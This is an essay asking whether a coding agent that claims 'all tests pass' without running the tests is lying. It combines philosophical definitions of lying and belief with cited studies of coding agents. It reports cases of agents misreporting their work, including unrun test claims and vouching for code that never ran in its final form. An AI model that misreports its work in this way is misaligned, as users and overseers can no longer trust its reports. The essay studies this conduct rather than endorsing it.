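# Whether a language model holds any belief about program behavior it never simulated

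## What does a coding agent claim when it says "all tests pass"?

A coding agent is a system that uses a language model to write, change and run programs for a user. When it finishes a task, it writes the user a short report, which often includes a sentence such as "all tests pass". Sometimes that sentence is false and the agent never ran the tests. The usual definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, so this may not be a lie, although many people would call it one. An agent that never ran the code, and never worked out what the code does, may have no belief about whether the tests pass. Whether it has one is partly a philosophical question about what beliefs are and what lying requires, and partly an empirical question about what language models compute when they read and write code.

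### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or start a program by itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as running a command. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

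The transcript is the complete record of such a session. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it to include the model's outputs, tool calls and reasoning, along with the results that came back. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the session. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

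Written reasoning is text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. People outside the company that runs the model often see little of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. Only 670 contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, so the text was probably a summary of the reasoning.

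A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) gives the standard notation. For an input $x$, a model with $L$ layers of computation produces a hidden state $h_i^{(l)}(x)$ at every token position $i$ and every layer $l$ from 0 to $L$. Each hidden state consists of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is fixed for the model. Hidden states do not appear in the transcript. Researchers can read them only with access to the model's internals, which in practice mostly means models that anyone can download.

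### A small program and its test

A unit test is code that runs a program, or one part of it, on a fixed input and compares the result with the correct answer. A test runner runs a set of these tests and prints which passed. Programmers have long judged code this way, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied the practice to language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 small programming problems, the HumanEval benchmark, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and counted a solution as correct if it passed the tests.

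One of these problems asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers at even positions. Python, the programming language of the benchmark, counts positions from 0, so the even positions hold the first entry, the third, the fifth and so on. In the list [5, 8, 7, 1] those entries are 5 and 7. Both are odd, and the answer is 12. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, print a failed attempt at the problem. With shorter variable names, it is this program:

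```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

The fault is in the third line. There `i` takes the values 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the program walks the odd positions. A correct program starts from 0:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
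            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

One test for the function is a single line:

```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
```

The faulty program returns 1, so it fails the test. It also fails the two other examples that Chen and colleagues supply with the problem. But it would pass a badly chosen test such as [2, 4, 6], which contains no odd numbers, because both programs return 0. A program can therefore pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, so an agent that says "all tests pass" is only making a claim about the tests.

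Suppose a user asks a coding agent for this function, in a project that already contains the test with [5, 8, 7, 1]. The agent reads a file or two, writes the faulty program and ends its turn with "I've added the function. All tests pass." It never started the test runner. This is an unrun report, meaning a statement that tests pass made by an agent that did not run them. A current model would probably not get a task this small wrong, but a person can check the example by hand in a minute. In a real project, the code may run to thousands of lines, and nobody can tell at a glance what it does.

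In real work, coding agents sometimes claim that tests pass without having run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a session whose report included the sentence "All tests pass." although the log contained only file reads and text searches. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents had to build other agents, describes similar cases. Records contradicted six reports on newly created agents, and in four of these the reporting agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, although the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run.

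### Three claims in one sentence

A developer who reads "all tests pass" in a report will normally take three things from it:

1. The agent ran the tests (the run claim).
2. In that run, every test passed (the result claim).
3. The code does what the tests demand (the behavior claim).

One of these claims can be true when the other is false. If the agent had written the correct program but still skipped the test, the behavior claim would have been true, by luck or by skill, and the run claim would still have been false. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, there had been runs, but they were of older versions and could not show how the delivered file behaves.

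An agent can also make a claim about behavior without mentioning tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added some code and assured the user that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but it was wrong about the edit's effect, which nothing in the session had shown when it made the claim.

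If the agent ran no tests, the result claim has nothing to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a similar case, in which a beggar with no children pleads that all his children need medical attention. On the traditional definition, if he takes his statement to be neither true nor false, he does not lie in making it, even if he means to deceive. This matters little for a report of tests that were never run. An agent that knows there was no run also knows there was no result, so the result claim can be judged the same way as the run claim.

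To check the run claim, it is enough to compare the agent's report with the log of tool calls, which the harness records and the agent does not write. Parikh (2026) does this mechanically in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. He gives agents small repositories to work on, compares each final message with the agent's command log, and counts, among other things, the runs in which an agent claimed passing tests without having run any. To check the behavior claim, someone has to execute the test. Neither check requires a view about what the agent believed.

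Yang and colleagues distinguish claims in a report that conflict with the evidence from claims that go beyond it, which aren't necessarily false. Counting claims of every kind, they found at least one that conflicted with or went beyond the evidence in 37.24% of 435 sampled reports. In the example, the run claim conflicts with the log as soon as the agent makes it. The behavior claim is only unsupported at that point, but somebody later runs the test, gets 1 instead of 12, and finds that the claim is false.

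### What the agent had in front of it

One defense of the agent is that it never worked out what its program does, and so did not know that the test would fail. This may well be right. To know that the program returns 1, the agent would have had to execute it or simulate it. Simulating it means working out the output step by step without execution, either in written reasoning or inside the network. The transcript contains no execution, and perhaps there was no simulation.

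The defense covers only the claim about behavior. Whether the agent ran the tests is a fact about its own session, which it can establish without understanding the program. The evidence was also in the model's input. In the loop that Bolin describes, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, so when the model writes its final message, its input includes every earlier command and its output. A test run would appear there, but the example contains none.

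Long sessions are an exception. Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, and Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter summary when it passes a set length. The summary might omit the fact that the tests never ran, or suggest that they did. An agent continuing from it could then be wrong in good faith about what it did earlier. A missing entry is also easier to overlook than a present one, and a model may not use all the information in its input. These are reasons to be careful in judging the claim that the tests ran, but they don't bear on whether the agent had a belief about the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say of their own case that the agent may well have believed in the state it described. That is easy to accept for the state of the code, but much harder for a test run when the session contains no trace of one.

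An agent that writes "I ran the test suite and all tests pass" states the run claim. If its input shows that it never ran the tests, its beliefs about the code are beside the point. A bare "all tests pass", read strictly, is only about the code. Readers infer the run because people in software seldom write those words on any other basis. The difference between stating and implying matters to many philosophers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary misleads John but does not lie. If a bare "all tests pass" likewise only implies the run claim, the charge of lying has to rest on the behavior claim, about which the agent may have had no belief.

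### The puzzle

On the traditional account, a lie needs a speaker who believes the statement is false. Someone who asserts a falsehood while believing it true has made a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. There are none, but George is not lying, because he does not believe the statement is false. Lies and mistakes are easy to tell apart in such cases because people usually have a view on what they assert. An agent that wrote a program without running or simulating it may believe neither that the program passes nor that it fails. Its report is still false, and a user who relies on it is no better off than the victim of a lie.

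Five descriptions of the case are in play. Applied to the behavior claim, they come to this:

- Lie: the agent believed that the program fails the test, and reported success so that the user would believe otherwise.
- Honest error: the agent believed, on some basis, that the program passes, and was wrong.
- Confabulation: the agent filled a gap with a plausible account, unaware of the gap and with no intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of memory disorders, and the medical reference work StatPearls records the nickname "honest lying".
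- Motivated inattention: some incentive, such as a reward for finished work, kept the agent from looking at evidence that might have been unwelcome, without any decision to avoid it.
- Willful ignorance: the agent suspected that the program fails and deliberately did not find out.

These explanations differ in how much they assume about the agent's view of its own program. An agent that lies must believe the program fails. Willful ignorance requires at least a suspicion that it fails, and honest error requires a belief that it works. Confabulation and motivated inattention can occur without any prior view of whether the program passes, so they are the natural candidates if the agent never had one.

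## Must a liar believe that the statement is false?

To lie, on the traditional definition, is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the definition into four conditions:

1. Statement: the speaker states something in language. Nobody lies by omission on this view, so an agent that skips the tests and doesn't mention them hasn't lied.
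2. Untruthfulness: the speaker believes the statement to be false.
3. Addressee: the speaker addresses someone it takes to be a person who can understand the statement. A report that an agent writes only for another program would not qualify.
4. Intention to deceive: the speaker intends the addressee to believe the statement.

A definition of lying is a believed-false definition if it includes the untruthfulness condition, which requires the liar to believe that the statement is false. Under such a definition, an agent with no beliefs about its own code could not lie about it.

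The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, though some philosophers disagree. Viebahn reviews the survey evidence in *What does it take to tell a lie?*. Turri and Turri asked people about a man who tried to lie but said something true, and 90 percent answered that he "only thinks he lied". Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that people had taken this as a question about whether the statement was true. When they reworded both answers to say that it was, a clear majority chose the answer that he lied. So if an agent reports test results without running the tests, running them later can't show whether it lied.

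### Is it enough not to believe the statement?

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed in 1977 that a liar believes either that the statement is false or that it is not true. They included the second option because they thought some statements are neither true nor false, such as a childless beggar's plea for his children. That option makes no difference to the claim that a program passes a set of tests, because the program either passes or it doesn't. To lie in making that claim, the speaker must still believe that the code does not pass.

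A person can lack the belief that a statement is true without believing that it is false, for example because they have never thought about it. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, describes lying as assertion in which the speaker's "requisite belief is missing", which requires only the absence of a belief. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise counts a statement as insincere if the speaker believes it false or doesn't believe it true. Under not-believed-true definitions like these, an agent that never formed a view of its code can lie about it.

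In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, Shiffrin (2019) gives a reason for drawing the line there. People need to be able to trust others to say what they think, above all when they are in conflict and want to settle it without force. Someone who presents a claim as true without believing it acts on a motive that would make such trust irrational if everyone knew of it. This applies equally to a speaker with no view and to one who believes the opposite, and Shiffrin has written elsewhere that agnostics lie when they assert something without qualification. A user reading an agent's report has a similar need, because the report is useful only if it reflects what the agent found.

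The usual objection is that this counts too many statements as lies. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili considers a speaker who has no idea whether a statement is true and makes it anyway for some other purpose. Philosophers call such indifference to truth bullshit, and Marsili classes it as misleading rather than lying. The objection rests on an intuition about how to use the word "lie", which Carson and a few others don't share.

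### Degrees of confidence

Doubt is also a problem for the believed-false definition. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) imagine a weatherman who knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 percent. He wants the golf course to himself, so he announces that it will rain. He does not outright believe that it will stay dry, so by the believed-false definition he isn't lying. Trpin et al. predict that the vast majority of people would say he is lying, but they did not run a survey.

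One repair, which Carson has offered as a stricter alternative, requires the speaker to believe that the statement is at least probably false. Marsili finds the threshold arbitrary. If "probably" means 75 percent, a speaker who is 75 percent sure that a statement is false can lie by making it, but one who is 60 percent sure cannot, and there seems to be no reason to treat them differently. He instead proposes the comparative insincerity condition, under which a liar must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. This condition excludes speakers who think the two equally likely and speakers who have no opinion.

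A simulation by Trpin and colleagues suggests that half-believed lies also do more damage in the long run than outright ones. In it, a learner estimates a coin's bias from its tosses while a liar supplies misleading predictions. A half-believed lie often turns out to be true, so the learner takes longer to stop trusting the liar. The learner is an idealized reasoner, and people may respond differently. But the same mechanism would apply when a competent agent reports on code it never ran, because much of that code would work.

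### Does the speaker expect to leave the hearer worse off?

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, drops the requirement of belief. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain and says that it won't. This is too little confidence to count as a belief, yet the speaker wrongs the hearer in the same way as an ordinary liar, only less severely. Krauss compares drawing the line at belief to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. He proposes instead a "worse-off requirement", under which a liar must expect that the hearer, on trusting the statement, will end up with a less accurate degree of confidence in it than before.

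Krauss does not commit himself to one measure of accuracy. A common choice is squared error, which makes the condition easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the speaker's confidence that the code passes its tests, and $h$ the hearer's. If the code passes, the hearer's error is $(1-h)^2$, and if it fails, the error is $h^2$. The speaker therefore expects an error of

$$E(h) = c(1-h)^2 + (1-c)h^2 = (h-c)^2 + c(1-c).$$

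This is smallest when $h = c$, so from the speaker's point of view the best confidence for the hearer to have is the speaker's own. Now suppose that a user starts at 0.5 and the report "all tests pass" moves the user to 0.9. The change in expected error is

$$E(0.9) - E(0.5) = (0.9-c)^2 - (0.5-c)^2 = 0.56 - 0.8c.$$

The speaker expects harm when the change is positive, which happens whenever $c$ is below 0.7, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.9. An agent that is 30 percent confident in its code expects error to increase by 0.32, and one that is 50 percent confident expects an increase of 0.16. Even an agent that is 60 percent confident, and so thinks its code probably works, meets the condition. Krauss wants this result. In his example, a speaker with a confidence of 0.51 moves a hearer from 0.5 to 0.8, and he considers this speaker blameworthy in the same way as a liar.

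If the speaker has no degree of belief, there is no $c$ to put into the formula. Using 0.5 would be a mistake, because that is an estimate that passing and failing are equally likely, and a speaker who has never considered the question has made no such estimate. Letting $c$ take every value from 0 to 1 doesn't settle the question either, since the result then ranges from an increase in error of 0.56 to a decrease of 0.24. One could rule that an undefined quantity is not greater than zero, so that the speaker does not lie, but that ruling would have nothing to do with the risk to the hearer, which was Krauss's reason for proposing the condition.

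Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, answers Krauss with three cases, which carry over easily to code:

- The speaker is certain that the code fails and knows that the hearer is certain that it passes. The speaker says that it passes. This looks like a lie, but the hearer was already as wrong as possible, so the speaker expects no further harm.
- Everything is the same, except that the hearer starts at 0.9 and becomes slightly more confident. Now the speaker does expect harm. Krauss had complained that the belief requirement separates cases that are nearly alike, and his own condition does the same here.
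- Speaker and hearer are both 80 percent confident that the code passes, and the speaker says that it does. The hearer's confidence rises above 0.8, which the speaker regards as the right level. The speaker is trying to tell the truth but meets the condition.

Krauss presents the requirement as necessary for lying but does not argue that it is sufficient, so he need not call the last case a lie. However, he says liars deserve blame because of the harm they expect to do, so on his account the truthful speaker deserves blame for the same reason.

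Marsili argues in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* that if all lies are wrong in the same way, and the speaker expects no harm in some of them, then expected harm can't be what makes lies wrong. He thinks a definition should first fit the cases that people recognize as lies. Intuitions differ about the speaker at 0.51, so that borderline case can't decide between the two conditions. Marsili thinks every lie is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, more or less severely, and that expected harm measures how bad an attempt to deceive is.

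That seems a better place for Krauss's idea, because his threshold depends on the hearer. Suppose an agent's confidence in its code is 0.6. If its report raises a neutral user's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and the agent expects to do harm. If the same report raises a skeptical user's confidence from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the agent expects to do good. It would be odd if the same report, made with the same confidence, could be a lie to the first user but not to the second.

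### Must a liar know that the statement is false?

Some philosophers think a liar must know that the statement is false, not just believe it. Their main argument starts from the rule that one should assert only what one knows. If lying is cheating at assertion, and cheating means knowingly breaking the rule, then a liar must know that they are breaking it. Marsili replies in *Lying* that this argument supports only a weaker condition, because speakers knowingly break the rule whenever they assert something they know they do not know to be true.

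He also gives counterexamples. Pinocchio owes a friend 15 liras, has 20 in a hidden pocket, and says that he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin does the same, but the twin's pocket has a hole and some of the money has fallen out. The twin still believes that he has the money, but he is at best right by luck, so he doesn't know that his statement is false. Yet it is hard to see why Pinocchio would have lied and his twin would not. In another case, Pinocchio is told at a seance that his grandfather left everything to a woman, concludes that it must be his aunt, and spitefully tells her that the money went to charity. He lies to her even though his grounds for believing she is the heir are absurd.

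The same problem would arise with code. Suppose an agent misreads a loop, concludes that its program must fail, and reports success to please the user. If lying required knowing that the statement is false, the agent would not have lied, because its belief rested on poor reasoning. Marsili's cases give good reason to reject that conclusion.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each condition to five states of mind an agent might have when it asserts the behavior claim to a user. It assumes the agent meets any other conditions for lying. The percentages are the agent's confidence that the code passes. For the condition about accuracy, the user's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

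| What a liar must do | Believes the claim false | 30% confident | 50% confident | No attitude | Believes the claim true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know that it is false | Met if the belief is knowledge | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Believe it false, or not true | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Believe it at least probably false | Met | Depends on "probably" | Not met | Not met | Not met |
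| Think it more likely false than true | Met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Expect to leave the hearer less accurate | Met | Met | Met | No verdict | Not met, if confidence is above 70% |
| Not believe it true | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met |

Some of the entries depend on what counts as a belief. Trpin and colleagues mention the view that thinking something likely is enough for believing it. On that view, an agent that is 30 percent confident that its code works believes that the code fails, so its report would be a lie under the believed-false definition.

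If an agent never considered what its program does, and so neither believes nor disbelieves its own report, the report is a lie only if lying means saying something one does not believe to be true. Anyone who finds it obvious that the agent lied has either accepted this definition or assumed that the agent had some view about the program.

Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum*, discusses an approach on which a speaker is untruthful if she is disposed to reject her statement in thought when she considers it. A case that supports this approach is a British professor who judges, on the evidence, that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, but whose hiring decisions suggest that deep down she believes otherwise. To fend off budget cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. It is unclear what she believes, yet she seems plainly untruthful. The approach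 would change the verdict on an agent that has no view of its program but would conclude that the program fails if it considered the question. That agent might be untruthful in saying that the program works, even before it considers the question.

Pepp herself rejects this analysis, because a speaker can think of the same person or thing in two ways, and accept a statement when thinking of it in one way but reject it when thinking of it in the other. Her example is a man who has heard of Paderewski the politician and Paderewski the musician but doesn't realize they are the same person. Such confusions are unlikely to affect a simple test report. The harder question for the agent's case is whether being ready to reject a claim counts as already having a view of it. The answer depends on what it takes to have a belief.

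### Must a liar intend to deceive?

The traditional definition also requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement, partly to exclude jokes and irony. Someone who says "What a lovely day" in pouring rain believes the statement is false but doesn't intend anyone to believe it.

If lying requires an intention to deceive, someone accusing a coding agent of lying would have to establish that intention as well as the belief that the statement is false. The agent could have the intention without the belief, since it can aim to make a user believe that the tests pass without having any view on whether they do. Simpson's liar, however, must want the hearer to be wrong about the matter as the liar sees it, and a speaker with no view can't want that. Simpson's liar also tries to deceive the hearer about what the liar believes, which a speaker with no view can do by pretending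 to have one. Some versions of the intention condition treat deception about the speaker's belief as sufficient.

Many philosophers have dropped the condition that a liar must intend to deceive, because some lies aren't meant to be believed. Viebahn retells two examples from Carson. In one, a witness to a murder says he saw nothing because the murderer has threatened to kill him if he testifies, but the investigator has video showing that he saw it. In the other, a student caught cheating denies it to a dean who has proof but punishes only those who confess. Both seem to lie, though neither needs to be believed or can reasonably hope to deceive someone who knows the truth.

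Those who think lying requires an intention to deceive have replied that concealing information is already deceptive, or that the witness is under duress and so isn't really asserting anything. They seem to be losing the argument, because Marsili reports in *Lying and Insincerity* that more people now agree that lying does not require this intention.

If lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, something else has to separate lies from jokes. A popular proposal is that a liar takes responsibility for the truth of the statement. In one of Carson's definitions, the liar speaks in a context where making the statement amounts to guaranteeing that it is true, and does not believe the context is of some other kind. This definition suits coding agents fairly well because much of it concerns the context, which an observer can examine. A user who asks an agent for work is entitled to rely on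 the agent's report on it. A plain "all tests pass" gives the user a guarantee, unlike "This should pass the tests, but I haven't run them."

### The claim that the tests were run

The claim about the run must be judged separately from the claim about the program's behavior. Suppose an agent has read and understood a session record with no test run in it, then writes "I ran the tests and they all pass". It believes on good grounds that no run took place, so its state of mind belongs in the first column of the table, where every condition is met, including knowledge. If it also guarantees the statement or intends the user to believe it, it lies about the run on all of these definitions. If a faulty summary of the session misled the agent, it made an honest error. If the agent overlooked the gap in the record and formed no belief about the run, whether it lied depends on the definition, in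 the same way as for the behavior claim.

An agent that says only "all tests pass" implies that it ran the tests but doesn't say so. Viebahn describes a test on which a statement is misleading rather than a lie if the speaker could consistently reply, "I didn't claim that, I only claimed this." The agent could reply that it never claimed to have run anything and only claimed that the tests pass. That excuse is weak but consistent, so by Viebahn's test the agent misled the user about the run without lying about it. Ordinary speakers may still call it a lie. Reins and Wiegmann asked people about eight cases in which a speaker implied something they did not believe, and in seven of them the average rating was on the side of lying.

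## Can a person or a model believe something it has never considered?

An agent that never examined its program might still have a belief about it, because people believe many things that they aren't thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. When he does, his belief is occurrent, meaning active in his thought at that moment. The rest of the time it is dispositional, meaning he still holds it and it would show in how he answered, reasoned and acted if ties came up. An agent could likewise form a belief about whether its program works while writing the code, and still hold that belief when it writes its report.

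The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Hardly anyone has considered this, but most people would agree at once. Many philosophers call it a tacit belief, one that people don't store separately but can quickly derive from what they do store. If tacit beliefs are real beliefs, an agent might believe something about its program's output without having considered what the output is.

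### Four beers and the number 112

*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Cynthia, who has stored the information that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also seems to believe that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in the fridge, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would say so if asked, would be surprised to learn otherwise, and relies on it in what she does. She can't have stored each of these beliefs separately, so one natural explanation is that she stores a few core beliefs and holds the rest tacitly.

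The second case is the claim that 112 is not divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a few seconds. But Schwitzgebel thinks most people don't believe the claim until they have done the sum, and are only disposed to believe it before then. He cites the philosopher Robert Audi for this distinction and adds that it is not a sharp one.

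A dispositional belief is a state someone is already in, while a disposition to believe is a readiness to enter that state on considering the question. Asking the person won't distinguish the two, because both lead to the same answer. They differ in what happens before anyone asks. Cynthia's belief already affects what she does, so she will put a cake in the fridge without wondering whether a hundred bottles are in the way. By contrast, someone who has to share 112 coins among three people but hasn't done the sum starts dealing them out without expecting one to be left over.

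How quickly a person can derive a conclusion isn't enough to settle whether they already believe it. Speed comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so there is no sharp boundary between what a person tacitly believes and what merely follows from their beliefs. The 112 case also suggests that even a conclusion the person could derive quickly may not count as a belief if they have to derive it before it can affect anything.

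### How much work does the program need?

Here are two Python functions. Both return 12.

```python
def quick():
    return 3 * 4

def slow():
    x = 4
    for i in range(1000):
        x = (3 * x + 1) % 17
    return x
```

The loop in `slow` runs a thousand times, each time multiplying `x` by 3, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 17.

A programmer who has read `quick` is in Cynthia's position. Even if they never thought "this function returns 12", they would use the function as though it returned 12 and would be startled to see 13. The code of `slow` also determines its result, but someone who has only read it doesn't know which number from 0 to 16 it will return. That person doesn't believe that `slow` returns 12, and is at most disposed to believe it after a lot of work.

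The amount of work needed to find the answer depends on the method as well as the program. The first values of `x` are 13, 6, 2, 7 and 5. After 16 rounds `x` is back at 4 and the sequence repeats, so 62 full cycles account for 992 rounds, and the remaining 8 lead to 12. A reader who notices the repetition has to work out 16 rounds instead of 1,000. A computer runs the whole loop in less than a millisecond, so an agent that can execute code can always get the answer quickly. But being able to find something out quickly is not the same as believing it. Someone with a phone book can quickly look up any number in it without already having a belief about each one.

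The faulty program from the running example lies between these two. Given [5, 8, 7, 1], it visits positions 1 and 3, finds 8 and 1, skips the 8 because it is even, and returns 1. Tracing these steps takes about as much effort as the sum for 112. On Schwitzgebel's view of such cases, a programmer who wrote this function but never traced it would be disposed to believe that it returns 1 for this list, but would not yet believe it.

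The same programmer probably does believe, without tracing the function, that it returns 12, because that is the correct answer and people tend to assume that what they have just written does what they meant it to do. This is a problem for the idea that people believe whatever they can quickly derive. The programmer could derive 1 from the program's text and 12 from its purpose, and so would believe both. Schwitzgebel raises a more extreme version of this problem, in which a person with any two conflicting representations would tacitly believe everything, because everything follows from a contradiction. It is more natural to say that the programmer believes the function works and is disposed to change that belief on tracing it.

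An agent might assume, as the programmer does, that the code does what it was written to do, in which case its false report about the code is an honest error. If it lacks that assumption, it is only ready to conclude that the program fails once it examines it, and on Schwitzgebel's distinction that readiness is not yet a belief. Whether a program is like `quick` or `slow` for a given model depends on how much the model can work out without running anything.

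### Three theories of belief

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes would lie in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its dispositional attitudes in its weights, the numbers that training fixes. On this view, a model is unlikely to have a dispositional belief about a new program. The program didn't exist during training, so unless the training data included a near copy, the weights can hold only general knowledge about code. Anything more specific has to be in the activations the model computes from the program, or in the text of the session.

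#### Representationalism

Most philosophers of mind hold some version of representationalism, the view that believing something involves having a mental representation of it. The representation must also play the right role, which includes being available for reasoning and planning. Chalmers explains that the role matters because a system that represents a state of affairs might believe that it holds, want it to hold, or only suppose it for the sake of argument.

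For a representationalist, a model explicitly believes that a program it never examined passes or fails its test only if it formed a state with that content and the state was available to guide what it did next. The representationalist could still say that the model tacitly believed whatever followed quickly from its other representations, but would then have to explain why this doesn't also give people the belief about 112. Schwitzgebel also objects that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and he doubts that anyone could test for one. Cynthia might answer faster about Lucky Lager than about beer, but that could just reflect how long it takes to process the words.

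The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a chess computer whose many specific strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, though its program contains no rule to do so. A model could similarly declare success at the end of many tasks without representing that any one of them succeeded. A representationalist who counts such a pattern as a belief, regardless of what produces it, is close to giving up representationalism.

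#### Dispositionalism

A dispositional theory treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares believing something to having a character trait such as a hot temper. Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to look there when she wants one, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person believes the claim to the extent that she matches the stereotype. Some mismatches don't count against the belief because something else explains them. For example, Joe may deny having beer because he is stingy with it, even though he believes it is there.

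The stereotype for believing that a program passes its test might include building further code on the program, not checking it when looking for bugs, and suspecting the test first if the test fails. An agent that has written a program but not examined it might do the first two and still not match the rest of the stereotype. For example, it might find the fault as soon as it is asked to trace the program, and choose to run the tests before saying whether the code is safe to release.

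In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between. His closest example is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realizes that he must take another route. He drives toward the bridge anyway the next morning, and again the day after. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed or to deny it. A careful description would set out what Ben would do in which circumstances.

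Like Ben, the agent had information that settled the question but acted as though it didn't. But Ben had once drawn the conclusion, while the agent had the line `range(1, len(lst), 2)` and never worked out what followed from it. There is therefore a weaker case for saying that the agent believes the program fails than for saying that Ben believes the bridge is closed.

The definitions of lying are also hard to apply to in-between cases. Even the not-believed-true definition, which is clear for agents with no view, is unclear when it is not quite right to say either that an agent believes its report or that it doesn't.

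*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) rejects Schwitzgebel's theory and disputes its supposed advantage over representationalism. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that other theories can allow for in-between cases of belief, since an internal representation may play only part of a belief's role. So one can judge an agent to be an in-between case without being a dispositionalist.

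#### Interpretationism

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson start from an observer trying to make sense of a system's behavior. For Dennett, a system believes something if attributing that belief, along with other beliefs and desires, captures a pattern in its behavior that would be hard to see otherwise. An observer of the coding agent could compare three attributions. If the agent believes the program passes, it should build on the function and not object to a test run. If it believes the program fails and wants to hide this, it should steer the user away from the test or change the test itself. If it has no belief either way, it should behave the same whether the program works or not, until something prompts it to check.

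A session in which an agent reads two files, writes one and reports success gives an observer very little evidence of what the agent believes, so more than one attribution may fit equally well. Dennett and Davidson accept that in such cases there may be no fact about which attribution is correct. This differs from the in-between verdict on Ben, whose dispositions are definite but amount to neither belief nor its absence. In the agent's case, two complete and incompatible descriptions would be equally good.

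### Do language models have beliefs at all?

All of this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents, which combine a model with memory and the ability to plan, have beliefs on almost every leading theory. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent there keeps a record of its observations in English, and the program feeds the important entries back to the model when the model plans the agent's day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like.

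Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief with a sentence in its memory. The sentence has a meaning and causes behavior that fits that meaning, as representationalists require. The agent also has suitable dispositions, and an observer would struggle to explain the string of conversations without mentioning the party.

On this account, a coding agent could come to believe its own report by writing it. Once the agent has written "all tests pass", that sentence is part of the input for its later turns, and the agent may plan on the assumption that it is true. The original report would still not have been sincere, because the agent didn't believe it when writing it, but the agent could be sincere if it repeats the claim later.

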